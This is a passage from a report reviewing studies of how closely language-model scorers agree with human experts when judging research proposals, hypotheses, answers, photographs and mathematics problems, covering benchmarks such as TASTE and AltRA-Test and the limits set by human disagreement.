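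The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, rises by no more than about a tenth. The paper tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, the panel's agreement was higher with the model's label than with the human label it replaced. One would expect a model that stays close to the majority to raise agreement in this way.

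The test worked well on one image dataset with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But in simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the humans fell below an alpha of 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha.

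### TASTE: an attempt to find labels that experts share

Some researchers have tried to raise agreement among human judges before comparing scorers with them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. Much of this research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the reference judgement usually has to be human opinion.

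Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the proposals. It read 93 human-written proposals from an Anthropic fellowship, worked out what questions might have prompted them, and wrote new proposals in answer to such questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained with three proposals each, or 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

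This arrangement also provides held-out humans. If one researcher's preference serves as the label, the two researchers in the other pair can check it, because they took no part in that discussion. They agreed with the label this often:

| Confidence of the researcher who gave the label | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
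| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first judgements agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which made them almost useless as a reference. By the formula above, even a perfect scorer could not have agreed with them more than about 62% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and were strongly confident in. It stayed near chance after discussion when judgements of every confidence level were counted, and was only 59% for strongly confident judgements made before discussion. Discussion may therefore have both improved the judgements and helped researchers recognise which ones deserved confidence.

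The 68% is also uncertain. It rests on only 58 preferences, and 30 of them came from one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%. But agreement rose at least somewhat for all seven researchers who still had strong-confidence preferences after discussion. Averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than cancel out random errors.

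### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
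| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the disagreements over weights are clearly a matter of taste. Experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts, but usually not before somebody has to choose a proposal. Misreadings, confusing texts and gaps in knowledge together account for about a third of the disagreements, and more time or clearer writing could prevent many of them. The agreement ceiling therefore depends on how carefully the experts work and what they know, as well as on the criterion.

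These experts had only 90 minutes to read the proposals for five questions and 60 minutes to discuss them. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that this comes to about ten minutes per proposal.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least two points. Among proposals for the same question, requiring the larger gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left just 18 comparisons. They therefore added pairs of proposals for different questions that the same researcher had scored. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

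Human agreement on these 92 pairs is harder to measure because often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals. It was estimated by drawing a held-out score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people, and checking whether the proposal favoured by the label had the higher score. It did 77% of the time, excluding ties, based on 85 pairs.

Baig and colleagues note that a more usual measure, which requires one held-out researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Their own estimate may be slightly low, because two people can use the same scale differently. But it drops to about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain without the four most frequent proposals, and it ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit of ten happens to remove. Human agreement is therefore probably between 70% and 83%. A scorer that captures the shared opinion of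 many researchers could still do better than one researcher, so human agreement is not a ceiling.

None of the 19 models came close in the main test. Fable 5 reached 60%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 59%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 58%. The lowest score was 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so every model except Fable 5 was within the range expected from guessing, and Fable 5 was only just outside it. If 19 scorers guessed independently at random, the best would typically get about 60%.

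There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it reached 62% on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals. But the models' ranking depended on the instructions. In the main test, models had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When told to give its own judgement instead, Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' earlier judgements. The benchmark is better evidence that models trailed the researchers than that any one model was the best.

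Part of the gap came from models apparently judging proposals on how well they answered the question, even though the instructions told both researchers and models to judge them on their merits. Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels when both proposals answered the same question, but 69% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised agreement on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points across five leading models, although there were only 18 such pairs.

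Disputed labels explain less of the gap. On the 63 pairs where most held-out scores supported the label, Fable 5 agreed with it only 64% of the time and Kimi K3 only 57%.

Some readers of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals while the models had not. One of the researchers behind the study replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Both the labels and the held-out scores were given after discussion, so the study does not show how the models compare with a researcher working alone.

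### What filtering buys and what it costs

Without filtering, TASTE could hardly have measured anything. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare generated proposals with human-written ones, without asking for confidence or holding discussions. The researchers agreed with each other about half the time, and each kind of proposal won about half the comparisons. With human–human agreement at 50%, a scorer's ceiling is 50% too, so no scorer could have done better than chance. The even split is also weak evidence on whether the human-written proposals were better.

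However, the remaining pairs are easier than the choices people usually face. Of the 1,071 overall scores in the full dataset, 72% were a 2 or a 3, so two typical proposals differ by at most one point, and the benchmark leaves such pairs out. A scorer that did well on TASTE might therefore be of little help to a funder who has already discarded the weak proposals and has to choose between close ones. The easier pairs also make the models' current results less impressive, because the models had trouble even with pairs that a researcher found clear.

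Filtering also reduced the variety of opinion. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79. The benchmark therefore measures agreement mainly with those three people, though others checked most of their labels. The same data also helped both justify the filters and estimate how well they worked, so agreement on new proposals could be lower.

A useful safeguard is to report results for both the filtered and unfiltered pairs, with human agreement for each. The filtered pairs show whether a scorer can recognise clear differences, and the unfiltered pairs show how common those differences are.

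### Should a scorer model the average expert or a particular one?

The ceiling of max(p, 1 − p) applies to a scorer that gives the same answer for every expert. Suppose 70% of investors always prefer ideas that are ready for the market, and 30% always prefer the most original ones. When these preferences conflict, a scorer that follows the majority matches a random investor 70% of the time, but it never matches anyone in the minority. A scorer that is given each investor's preference could match all of them.

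In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 307 product ideas that language models derived from patents. Experts with technical or business backgrounds gave about 3,100 scores on six criteria, such as technical validity and market size. Their agreement was often no better than chance. For ideas in language technology, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03 for technical validity and −0.23 for whether users needed the product, but 0.48 for market size.

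The researchers argue that this is not just noise, because the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. They measured this overlap by dividing the number of ideas that both experts in a pair put in their better half by the number that at least one of them did. The highest overlaps, such as 0.71, suggest shared judgement. But two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would overlap by about 0.33, and some of the reported values are barely higher.

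A comparison of three kinds of judge, all using Qwen3 language models, gives better evidence. One saw only the scoring instructions, another also saw examples of scores from other experts, and a third saw examples from the expert whose scores it had to predict. The third judge usually came closest to the expert's scores, especially with larger models. The judge without examples was often near chance.

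Some of this advantage may not carry over to pairwise agreement. Experts differed in strictness, and a judge that learns that one expert rarely gives high scores will predict that expert's scores better. But strictness, like any constant shift in scores, does not change which item of a pair an expert prefers. However, Hirota and colleagues found that personalised judges were also better at picking out the ideas an expert scored highly on technical validity, so strictness is probably not the whole explanation.

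The right target depends on the use. An assistant that sorts ideas for one investor should learn that investor's taste. A funding body that spends public money has more reason to follow a shared standard, but then it should check whether the scorer always overrules the same minority. Omar and colleagues showed in simulations that a model that follows the larger of two groups can easily pass their test while ignoring the smaller one. They suggest testing each group separately, or failing any model that makes a panel agree much more than people do.

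### When experts change their minds

Even a personalised scorer can't always match an expert who is inconsistent. The formulas for a group also apply to one person's repeated judgements. If an expert would pick A 80% of the time, the best possible scorer matches them 80% of the time, and the expert's second verdict matches the first only 68% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this inconsistency among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10, then did so again after a median of 23 days. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know that it would return. Its two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that the repeated ratings were identical. Individual ratings varied so much that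 a researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

Between the two rounds, the team fitted a language model to the first ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but ratings of the unchanged human-written idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each person's change on that idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the first.

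Fitting the model may still have helped. The 95% interval around the loss of 0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes a gain larger than the original one. The rise of 0.44 could also be due to chance, as its interval, from −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. Each participant had only one repeated idea, so an unusual rating of that idea distorted the correction for all their other ratings. The study shows that an apparent gain can be as small as the shift in people's ratings, and that this would have gone unnoticed without a repeated item.

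The researchers' priorities seemed more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much criteria such as originality and clarity contributed to the overall rating. This is encouraging for pairwise comparison, where a general rise in scores doesn't change which item is preferred. But if one item's score comes from the first round and the other's from the second, the rise can reverse a close preference. Random inconsistency remains a problem even within one round.

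Baig and colleagues had researchers judge proposals between March and June 2026 but told them to do so as if it were 1 February 2026. This should keep papers published after that date from making a proposal seem less novel. Measuring how often the same researcher would choose differently on another day would require showing them some pairs twice.

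## Do scorers match the oracle better on testable criteria?

Comparing agreement figures across studies can't settle this question, because the studies also differ in their items, oracles, scales and rules for ties. A fairer test has the same scorers and the same people judge the same items on several criteria. The few studies that do this mostly find closer agreement on criteria that a judge can check. But scorers often match people worst on feasibility, even though it looks testable.

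### One checkable criterion and two subjective ones

The best controlled comparison comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 1,182 answers that language models had given to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer on three criteria. Five language models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the answers on the same criteria.

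Task quality, graded from 0 to 2, measures whether the answer satisfies the task's constraints. Linguistic acceptability, also graded from 0 to 2, measures whether a native speaker would find the text grammatical and natural. The hallucinations criterion is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer contains unsupported content. The researchers treat only task quality as having a verifiable answer and class the other two criteria as subjective.

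They measured agreement by correlating scores rather than counting pairs. A correlation of 1 means two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. On task quality, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and a person and 0.474 between two people, so the models reached 88% of the human level. The figures were 0.207 and 0.357 (58%) on linguistic acceptability, and 0.239 and 0.364 (66%) on hallucinations.

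People agreed with each other more on task quality than on linguistic acceptability, which by itself lets a scorer agree with them more. But the correlation between two people was only about a third higher on task quality, while the correlation between models and people was twice as high. Higher agreement between people therefore explains only part of the models' higher correlation with them.

The choice of reference matters here too. The models' correlation with the average of all three raters on task quality was 0.519, which isn't comparable with the lower correlation of 0.474 between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared each model and a held-out rater with the same reference, the average of the other two raters. The models' correlations were again about 88%, 58% and 66% of the human ones.

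The paper expresses this second comparison as an angle. Subtracting a rater's average score on a criterion from each of that rater's 1,182 scores gives the coordinates of an arrow. Two raters' arrows point the same way if their scores rise and fall together, and are at a right angle if their scores are uncorrelated. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so for a single criterion the two measures are equivalent. On task quality, the models were on average 60.7° from the reference and the held-out person was 56.4° away, a gap of 4.3°. The gap was 11.0° on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° on hallucinations.

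The angle between two sets of scores also roughly estimates their pairwise agreement. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, a random pair of items has the same order in both sets with probability 1 − angle ÷ 180°. A right angle gives 50%, the agreement expected by chance.

This formula gives 66% for the models and 69% for a person on task quality, 58% and 64% on linguistic acceptability, and 59% and 65% on hallucinations. These percentages are approximate because grades of 0, 1 and 2 are not normally distributed and produce many ties. By this estimate, the rise from 58% to 88% of the human level corresponds to only about eight points of pairwise agreement.

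The difference between the criteria is probably not due to which answers were sampled. It appeared in each of the three subject areas, where the models reached 85% to 92% of the human level on task quality and 49% to 66% on the other two criteria. When the researchers randomly split the answers into halves, an angle typically differed by about 2.4° between the halves, less than the five to seven degrees that separate the gaps.

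Averaging several models helped on every criterion, but it matched a human rater only on task quality, where the average of two models was already closer to the reference than the held-out rater was. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, even the average of all five models was further from the reference than the rater, although comparing an average of five with one individual favours the models. The models apparently share a bias on these two criteria that averaging can't remove.

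The result on task quality is less impressive when measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Kappa was 0.339 between models and people and 0.464 between people, which puts the models at 73% of the human level rather than 88%. Task quality still ranks first, ahead of hallucinations at 56% and linguistic acceptability at 52%.

The percentages are lower partly because the models used a narrower part of the scale than people did, which reduces weighted kappa but not correlation. Correlation is the better guide for pairwise comparison, because compressing a scorer's marks into a narrower range doesn't change which of two items gets the higher mark.

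### How checkable were the criteria?

The study has only one checkable criterion, so the result could reflect something else about task quality, such as clearer instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous items, noisy labels or the models' familiarity with the material could also explain the difference.

Task quality is also not strictly testable, so "checkable" here means more checkable than the other criteria. If the three raters had all carried out the same check, their scores would have correlated far more strongly than 0.474.

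"Hallucinations" fits poorly in the subjective group, because somebody could often look up whether a claim about a bank's rules or a drug's side effects has support. The prompt barred browsing and limited the models to general knowledge, so they had to judge from memory. Their poor result on this criterion may therefore be due more to missing information than to taste.

A second dataset in the same study shows that a criterion's name can be a poor guide to how testable it is. The dataset contains answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, rated on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The rubric treated accuracy, which sounds like the most testable of these, as a matter of impression, based on whether the information *seemed* trustworthy and factually correct from general knowledge.

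The models' average correlation with people was 0.11 on accuracy, about the same as on helpfulness (0.10) and completeness (0.12), and slightly higher than on clarity (0.08). The released data don't identify individual raters, so we can't tell how much of this weak agreement came from people disagreeing with each other.

### When the second judge is another model

Two studies from the first section of this report compare several criteria on scientific hypotheses, but they measure agreement between two models, not agreement with a human oracle. This is weaker evidence because models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In the Indian-language data on linguistic acceptability, two models correlated at 0.356, about the same as two people (0.357), but a model and a person correlated at only 0.207.

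The difference was even larger when judges chose the better of two health answers. Over 2,430 pairs, kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. Models can therefore have a common standard that differs from people's.

For the biomedical hypotheses of Okonkwo and colleagues, the two models' scores correlated most strongly on experimental testability (0.839), followed by relevance to the assigned disease (0.813), specificity of the mechanism (0.791), novelty (0.774), and whether the strength of a claim matched the evidence for it (0.668). By the rough formula above, the models would order about 82% of pairs the same way on testability, 78% on novelty, and 73% on whether claims matched their evidence.

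The high figure for testability probably comes partly from how much the hypotheses varied in quality. One small model, BioMistral-7B, averaged about 1.7 out of 5 on testability when given a full chain of biological links, while the other five models averaged between 3.4 and 4.1. Two judges would correlate well even if they did little more than recognise the weak hypotheses. Agreement on the better models' hypotheses could be much lower.

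Experts largely agreed on strength of evidence, the criterion at the bottom, even though two models can disagree about it. Three experts with doctorates scored 55 sets of four hypotheses on this criterion, without knowing what information the writer of each hypothesis had received. The rank correlation between any two experts was between 0.76 and 0.81. This doesn't prove that experts agree better than models do, because the experts had easier comparisons to make. Each set included a hypothesis whose writer had not known the target disease, and these hypotheses received an average score of 1.00, the lowest possible.

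*EO-Agents*, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 160 hypotheses about observing the Earth, gives a wider spread. When the models were given only the text of each hypothesis, their scores correlated at 0.63 on tractability, 0.49 on novelty and 0.35 on importance. The 95% intervals for tractability (about 0.53 to 0.71) and importance (about 0.21 to 0.48) don't overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be chance.

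For importance, the correlation of 0.35 is again a better guide to pairwise agreement than the chance-corrected agreement of 0.14 mentioned earlier. GPT-5.2 rated importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude did in nearly every condition, which lowers the chance-corrected figure but doesn't affect pairwise preferences. By the same formula, the correlation corresponds to the two models agreeing on the order of about 61% of pairs, compared with 72% for tractability.

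Tractability is close to feasibility, so this result seems to support the idea that feasibility is easy to agree on, but the comparison with people in the rest of this section suggests otherwise. *EO-Agents* names the lack of human checks as its most important limitation.

### Originality trails groundedness

Park, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Path*, compared a model judge with human judges by counting pairs. They had language models solve puzzles in a text-based world, such as getting rid of a beehive with the objects at hand, and recorded each model's reasoning and actions at every step. The model judge then scored attempts that had not led straight to success. It rated their originality (departing from an object's usual use), elaboration (explaining the mechanism in depth) and groundedness (whether the stated reasoning justified the action).

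Two graduate-level annotators scored 296 of these attempts with the same information and definitions. The model judge's pairwise agreement with the human scores was 90% on groundedness, 86% on elaboration and 77% on originality. The correlations were in the same order, at 0.64, 0.62 and 0.41.

The percentages are surprisingly high for such correlations. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to agreement on about 63% of pairs, but the study reported 77%. One likely reason is that the study left out pairs with equal scores, though it's unclear from the description of the result how ties were counted. The order of the criteria is therefore more informative than the percentages, which aren't comparable with those from other studies.

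Park and colleagues attribute the lower figure for originality to its subjectivity. That is plausible, but they don't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other on each criterion. If the annotators also disagreed more about originality, the model may have come as close to the highest achievable agreement on originality as it did on groundedness. The annotators discussed the criteria in a calibration session before they started, which may have clarified some criteria more than others.

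None of the three criteria is strictly testable. Groundedness comes closest, because a judge can check from the text whether the reasoning supports the action. Judging originality requires knowing what people usually do with the object, which is not in the text.

### Feasibility breaks the pattern

Testability doesn't seem to be all that matters, because most of the evidence from people suggests that scorers don't do well on feasibility, even though an attempt to carry out a plan would show whether it works. In *Ideation Arena*, as mentioned earlier, models agreed with researchers less on feasibility than on any other criterion.

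A much smaller study points in the same direction. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to propose medical hypotheses from chains of earlier papers. At least three medical experts rated each hypothesis, as did a language model. The rank correlation between the language model's ratings and the experts' was 0.57 on clarity and 0.51 on impact. The paper describes the alignment on originality and feasibility as weaker, but it gives only one rank correlation, −0.08, and does not make clear which of the two it belongs to.

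The researchers point out that this comparison used only 15 hypotheses. With so few, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.8, and a correlation of −0.08 has one of roughly −0.6 to 0.5. These intervals overlap so much that the study can't establish an order among the criteria. Still, impact, usually among the more subjective criteria, did about as well as clarity.

The experts' feasibility ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for clarity, originality and impact. So a poor result on feasibility probably isn't because the experts' ratings varied too little for the model to match.

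*Distill, Debate, Discover* illustrates a problem with every comparison of this kind, because the same items can differ greatly on one criterion and only slightly on another. Two researchers ranked proposals from the study's own system and three others on each of ten topics. They placed the study's system well ahead of its strongest rival on novelty, significance and expected effectiveness, but nearly level with it on clarity and feasibility. Ties and accidental reversals are more likely when two items are nearly level, whatever the criterion. Lower agreement on feasibility in such a study could simply mean that the proposals were about equally feasible.

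In most disagreements, one rater declared a tie and the other did not. A model and a researcher agreed exactly in about 64% of comparisons and preferred opposite proposals in only 7% to 10%. The two researchers agreed exactly in just 44%, differed over whether there was a tie in 46%, and preferred opposite proposals in 10%. A criterion on which people often declare ties can therefore have low exact agreement but few direct contradictions. Each criterion also had only 30 pairs, three for each of ten topics, which is too few to rank five criteria with any confidence.

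Across all 100 topics, the two model judges ranked the same system first on feasibility. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the study's own system first, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked a rival first. Clarity can be judged from the text alone, so judges can disagree even when they have all the relevant information.

### Thousands of scientists on three criteria

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected far more human judgements. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to each rate five hypotheses that language models had generated from the research question in the scientist's own paper. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether the scientist would adopt the idea.

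The researchers turned these ratings into pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, which removes differences in strictness between scientists. They set aside 5,000 pairs for testing and left out pairs with equal ratings.

| Scorer | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
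| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Before training, the scorers did little better than chance on anything. The two figures near 40% are too far below 50% to be due to chance if each is based on thousands of pairs. They are probably this low because this judge gave many hypotheses almost the same middling score, and pairs with equal scores counted as misses.

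Training on scientists' ratings changed which criteria had the highest and lowest agreement. The best existing reward model had its lowest agreement on novelty, out of three criteria. The model trained on biologists' ratings had its highest agreement on novelty, a gain of 20 points, while feasibility gained only nine points and had the lowest agreement. Feasibility was also lowest for the model trained on social scientists' ratings. Agreement therefore depends on what a scorer has learned as well as on the criterion, and it can be higher on a subjective criterion than on a more testable one.

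The oracle in this study is one scientist's opinion, even on whether a hypothesis is true, because nobody ran the experiments that could settle it. The scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable, more feasible and less novel, so their ratings partly reflect attachment to their own ideas. Matching 67% of their preferences on probability does not mean the model can tell true hypotheses from false ones.

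Bao and colleagues compare these results with peer reviewers at 46 conferences, who agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time. Those reviewers judged different items and were not asked about novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so their agreement rate is not a matched reference. We do not know how often a second scientist would agree with the first on each criterion. Scientists may agree with each other less about feasibility than about novelty, in which case the 62% agreement on feasibility could be closer to its ceiling than the 69% on novelty.

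### How far the pattern holds

The table below puts the results side by side. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Oracle | Measure | Sample | Highest criterion | Lowest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Three human raters | Correlation, as a share of that between people | 1,182 answers | Task quality (88%) | Linguistic acceptability (58%) |
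| Park and colleagues | Two annotators | Pairwise agreement | 296 attempts | Groundedness (90%) | Originality (77%) |
| Bao and colleagues, biology model | Authors of the source papers | Pairwise agreement | Part of 5,000 pairs | Novelty (69%) | Feasibility (62%) |
| Bao and colleagues, social science model | Authors of the source papers | Pairwise agreement | Part of 5,000 pairs | Probability of being true (67%) | Feasibility (62%) |
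| Vasu and colleagues | Medical experts | Rank correlation | 15 hypotheses | Clarity (0.57) | Originality or feasibility (−0.08) |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | None; a second model | Correlation | 13,200 hypotheses | Testability (0.84) | Strength of evidence (0.67) |
| *EO-Agents* | None; a second model | Correlation | 160 hypotheses | Tractability (0.63) | Importance (0.35) |

Scorers seem to match people better when the judge can check the criterion against the text. For task quality, the judge looks for an answer that meets the stated constraints; for groundedness, a reason that supports an action; and for testability, as Okonkwo and colleagues define it, an experiment with a measurable outcome. Each of these criteria had the highest agreement in its study, although the only comparison for testability is between two models.

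Feasibility needs a different kind of check because whether a laboratory can finish an experiment depends on equipment, money, skill and luck, which a proposal describes only in part. The scorer and the expert therefore both have to guess. The experts in the study by Hirota and colleagues also had to guess, because they had only the ideas to judge. They agreed no better than chance on technical validity, though a prototype could have settled many of their disputes.

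Such predictions depend on what the judge can see. In *EO-Agents*, the models rated plans as less tractable when they received descriptions of the datasets as well as the hypothesis, with the average score falling from 3.94 to 3.36. A confident description of a plan can mislead two models in the same way, which would help explain why they agreed on tractability while models and people often disagree on feasibility.

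This distinction also explains the result on hallucinations. Whether a text contains a hallucination is a factual question, but the evidence lies outside the text, and the models relied on memory. They agreed with people about as much as they did on linguistic acceptability, and far less than on task quality.

However, scorers can struggle even when everything they need to judge is in the text. Judging linguistic acceptability takes a native speaker's intuition, and judging clarity takes a sense of what readers find difficult. The models did poorly on acceptability and disagreed with each other on clarity.

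The evidence for this is thin. Only Mukherjee and colleagues compare models and people with matched references on each criterion, and only one of their criteria is checkable. The distinction between checks on the text and checks in the world also comes from these results, so they can't test it independently. In a proper test, scorers and experts would predict the feasibility of the same plans, and somebody would then carry the plans out. If scorers matched the outcomes better than they matched the experts, much of the poor agreement on feasibility would be due to the experts' errors.

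## How well can scorers judge interestingness and novelty?

No experiment can show whether a plan was interesting, although carrying it out shows whether it was feasible. Anyone measuring how well a scorer judges interestingness therefore has to decide what counts as the right answer. Researchers have used people's ratings, a community's choices of work to single out, and the attention work later receives. A scorer can agree with one of these more than with another.

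### Three meanings of "interesting"

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, compared several meanings of "interesting" on the same photographs. They showed crowd workers 1,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, one at a time, and asked whether each was interesting. Most workers said yes to 99.9% of them, so the answers were useless for telling photographs apart. They then formed 2,500 pairs and asked five workers which image in each pair they found more interesting. At least four of the five agreed on 56% of the pairs. Random answers would have produced that much agreement on 37.5%, so people share some of their taste in photographs, but not very much.

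GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the same pairs in both orders. In 36% of them it picked whichever image came second both times, and the researchers dropped those pairs. On the rest, it matched the workers' majority 66.2% of the time. It matched 73.8% of the time when at least four workers agreed and 56.5% when they split three to two. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that model ratings of answers to open-ended questions also followed human ratings less closely when annotators disagreed or the answers were of similar quality.

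Flickr also records how many views, favourites and comments each photograph receives. The table gives agreement with these counts on the pairs where at least four workers agreed.

| Image with more… | Agreement with workers | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 68% | 75% |
| Favourites | 66% | 74% |
| Views | 62% | 64% |

GPT-4o matched comments and favourites about as often as it matched the workers (74%), although the workers and the comments agreed on only 68% of pairs. Its agreement with views was ten points lower. Reporting only one of these figures as "agreement on interestingness" would hide how much agreement depends on the reference.

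The workers had also chosen which image was more interesting to them personally. Abdullahu and Grabner tried to get personal answers from GPT-4o by telling it to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, aged 25 to 34 or 45 to 54. They removed answers that depended on the order of the images, and on the remaining 116 pairs all eight personas gave identical answers.

### How interesting is a maths problem?

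Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people online, all with some interest in mathematics. Each person rated ten mathematics problems from 0 to 100 for interestingness and difficulty. The problems came from a set of 18: eight from American school competitions, a variant of each, and two controls. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

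The researchers averaged the ratings of each problem and calculated R², the squared correlation between people's averages and each model's. For interestingness, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. By the rough formula used earlier, models in this range would order about 74% to 84% of pairs the same way as people's averages do. The highest values came from Mistral models, which were among the worst at matching people's ratings of difficulty.

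For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two halves, whose averages matched with an R² of 0.72. This is too low to be the ceiling they treat it as, because both halves are noisy, whereas a model is compared with the less noisy average of all raters. A standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) suggests that a scorer that perfectly predicted the crowd's true preferences would reach an R² of about 0.92. The best model was therefore good but still below the limit, and the weakest was far below it.

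Eighteen problems are also very few. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval around the best model's correlation of 0.78 would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. One of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?", which any scorer can recognise as less interesting than a competition problem, and including such an easy case raises the correlation.

When rating interestingness, the models seemed to rely on difficulty more than people did. For a typical participant, R² between ratings of interestingness and difficulty was 0.47. For the dedicated reasoning models it was about 0.9 or higher, and for most of the others above 0.8. Some of this gap is probably noise, because each participant rated each problem only once, while the models' repeated ratings could be averaged. But a scorer that treats hard problems as interesting would still underrate an easy, elegant one. When 48 competitors at the 2024 International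 Mathematical Olympiad explained why they found particular problems interesting, their most common reason was that the problem had a simple and elegant statement.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the spread of the ratings by measuring how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Two halves of the human raters were 9.5 points apart. Eleven of the twelve models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points from the human ratings, and Mistral 7B, a small older model, was closer, at 12.4. The Olympiad competitors disagreed widely about how important each of eleven possible reasons was, while most models gave only one or two different answers per reason in 50 attempts.

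This narrow spread isn't surprising, because asking one model 50 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 50 people. Pooling the ratings of four different models reduced the distance to 9.1 points, about the same as between two groups of people. The average is enough to predict which of two problems most people will prefer, but the spread matters for estimating how many will disagree.

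The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a scorer to filter generated problems is that models matched people's ratings poorly on problems written by models. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, and 30 new participants rated a selection of the valid ones. The model that best matched their ratings had a correlation of only 0.34, which corresponds to ordering about 61% of pairs correctly and could be due to chance. Models that matched people well on human-written problems did not do so reliably on these. Part of the drop may be because this set had no trivial problem like the control.

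### What mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses choices that mathematicians had already made, instead of ratings. The choices come from Mathlib, a shared library of theorems whose proofs the program Lean has checked. Mathematicians single out a small number of its 237,115 hand-written theorems in three ways. Contributors list the main results of each file in its documentation (3,205 theorems). Curators link to theorems from lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems and another of undergraduate topics. Contributors also call some theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems). Few theorems are singled out in more than one way.

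Gangloff then calculated features of each theorem that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, how poorly a language model predicts its wording, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the range of subfields those results come from. A simple statistical model learned one weight per feature and ranked theorems in files it had not been trained on. For comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with no training on these choices, rated how interesting each theorem was from its statement alone, with its name hidden.

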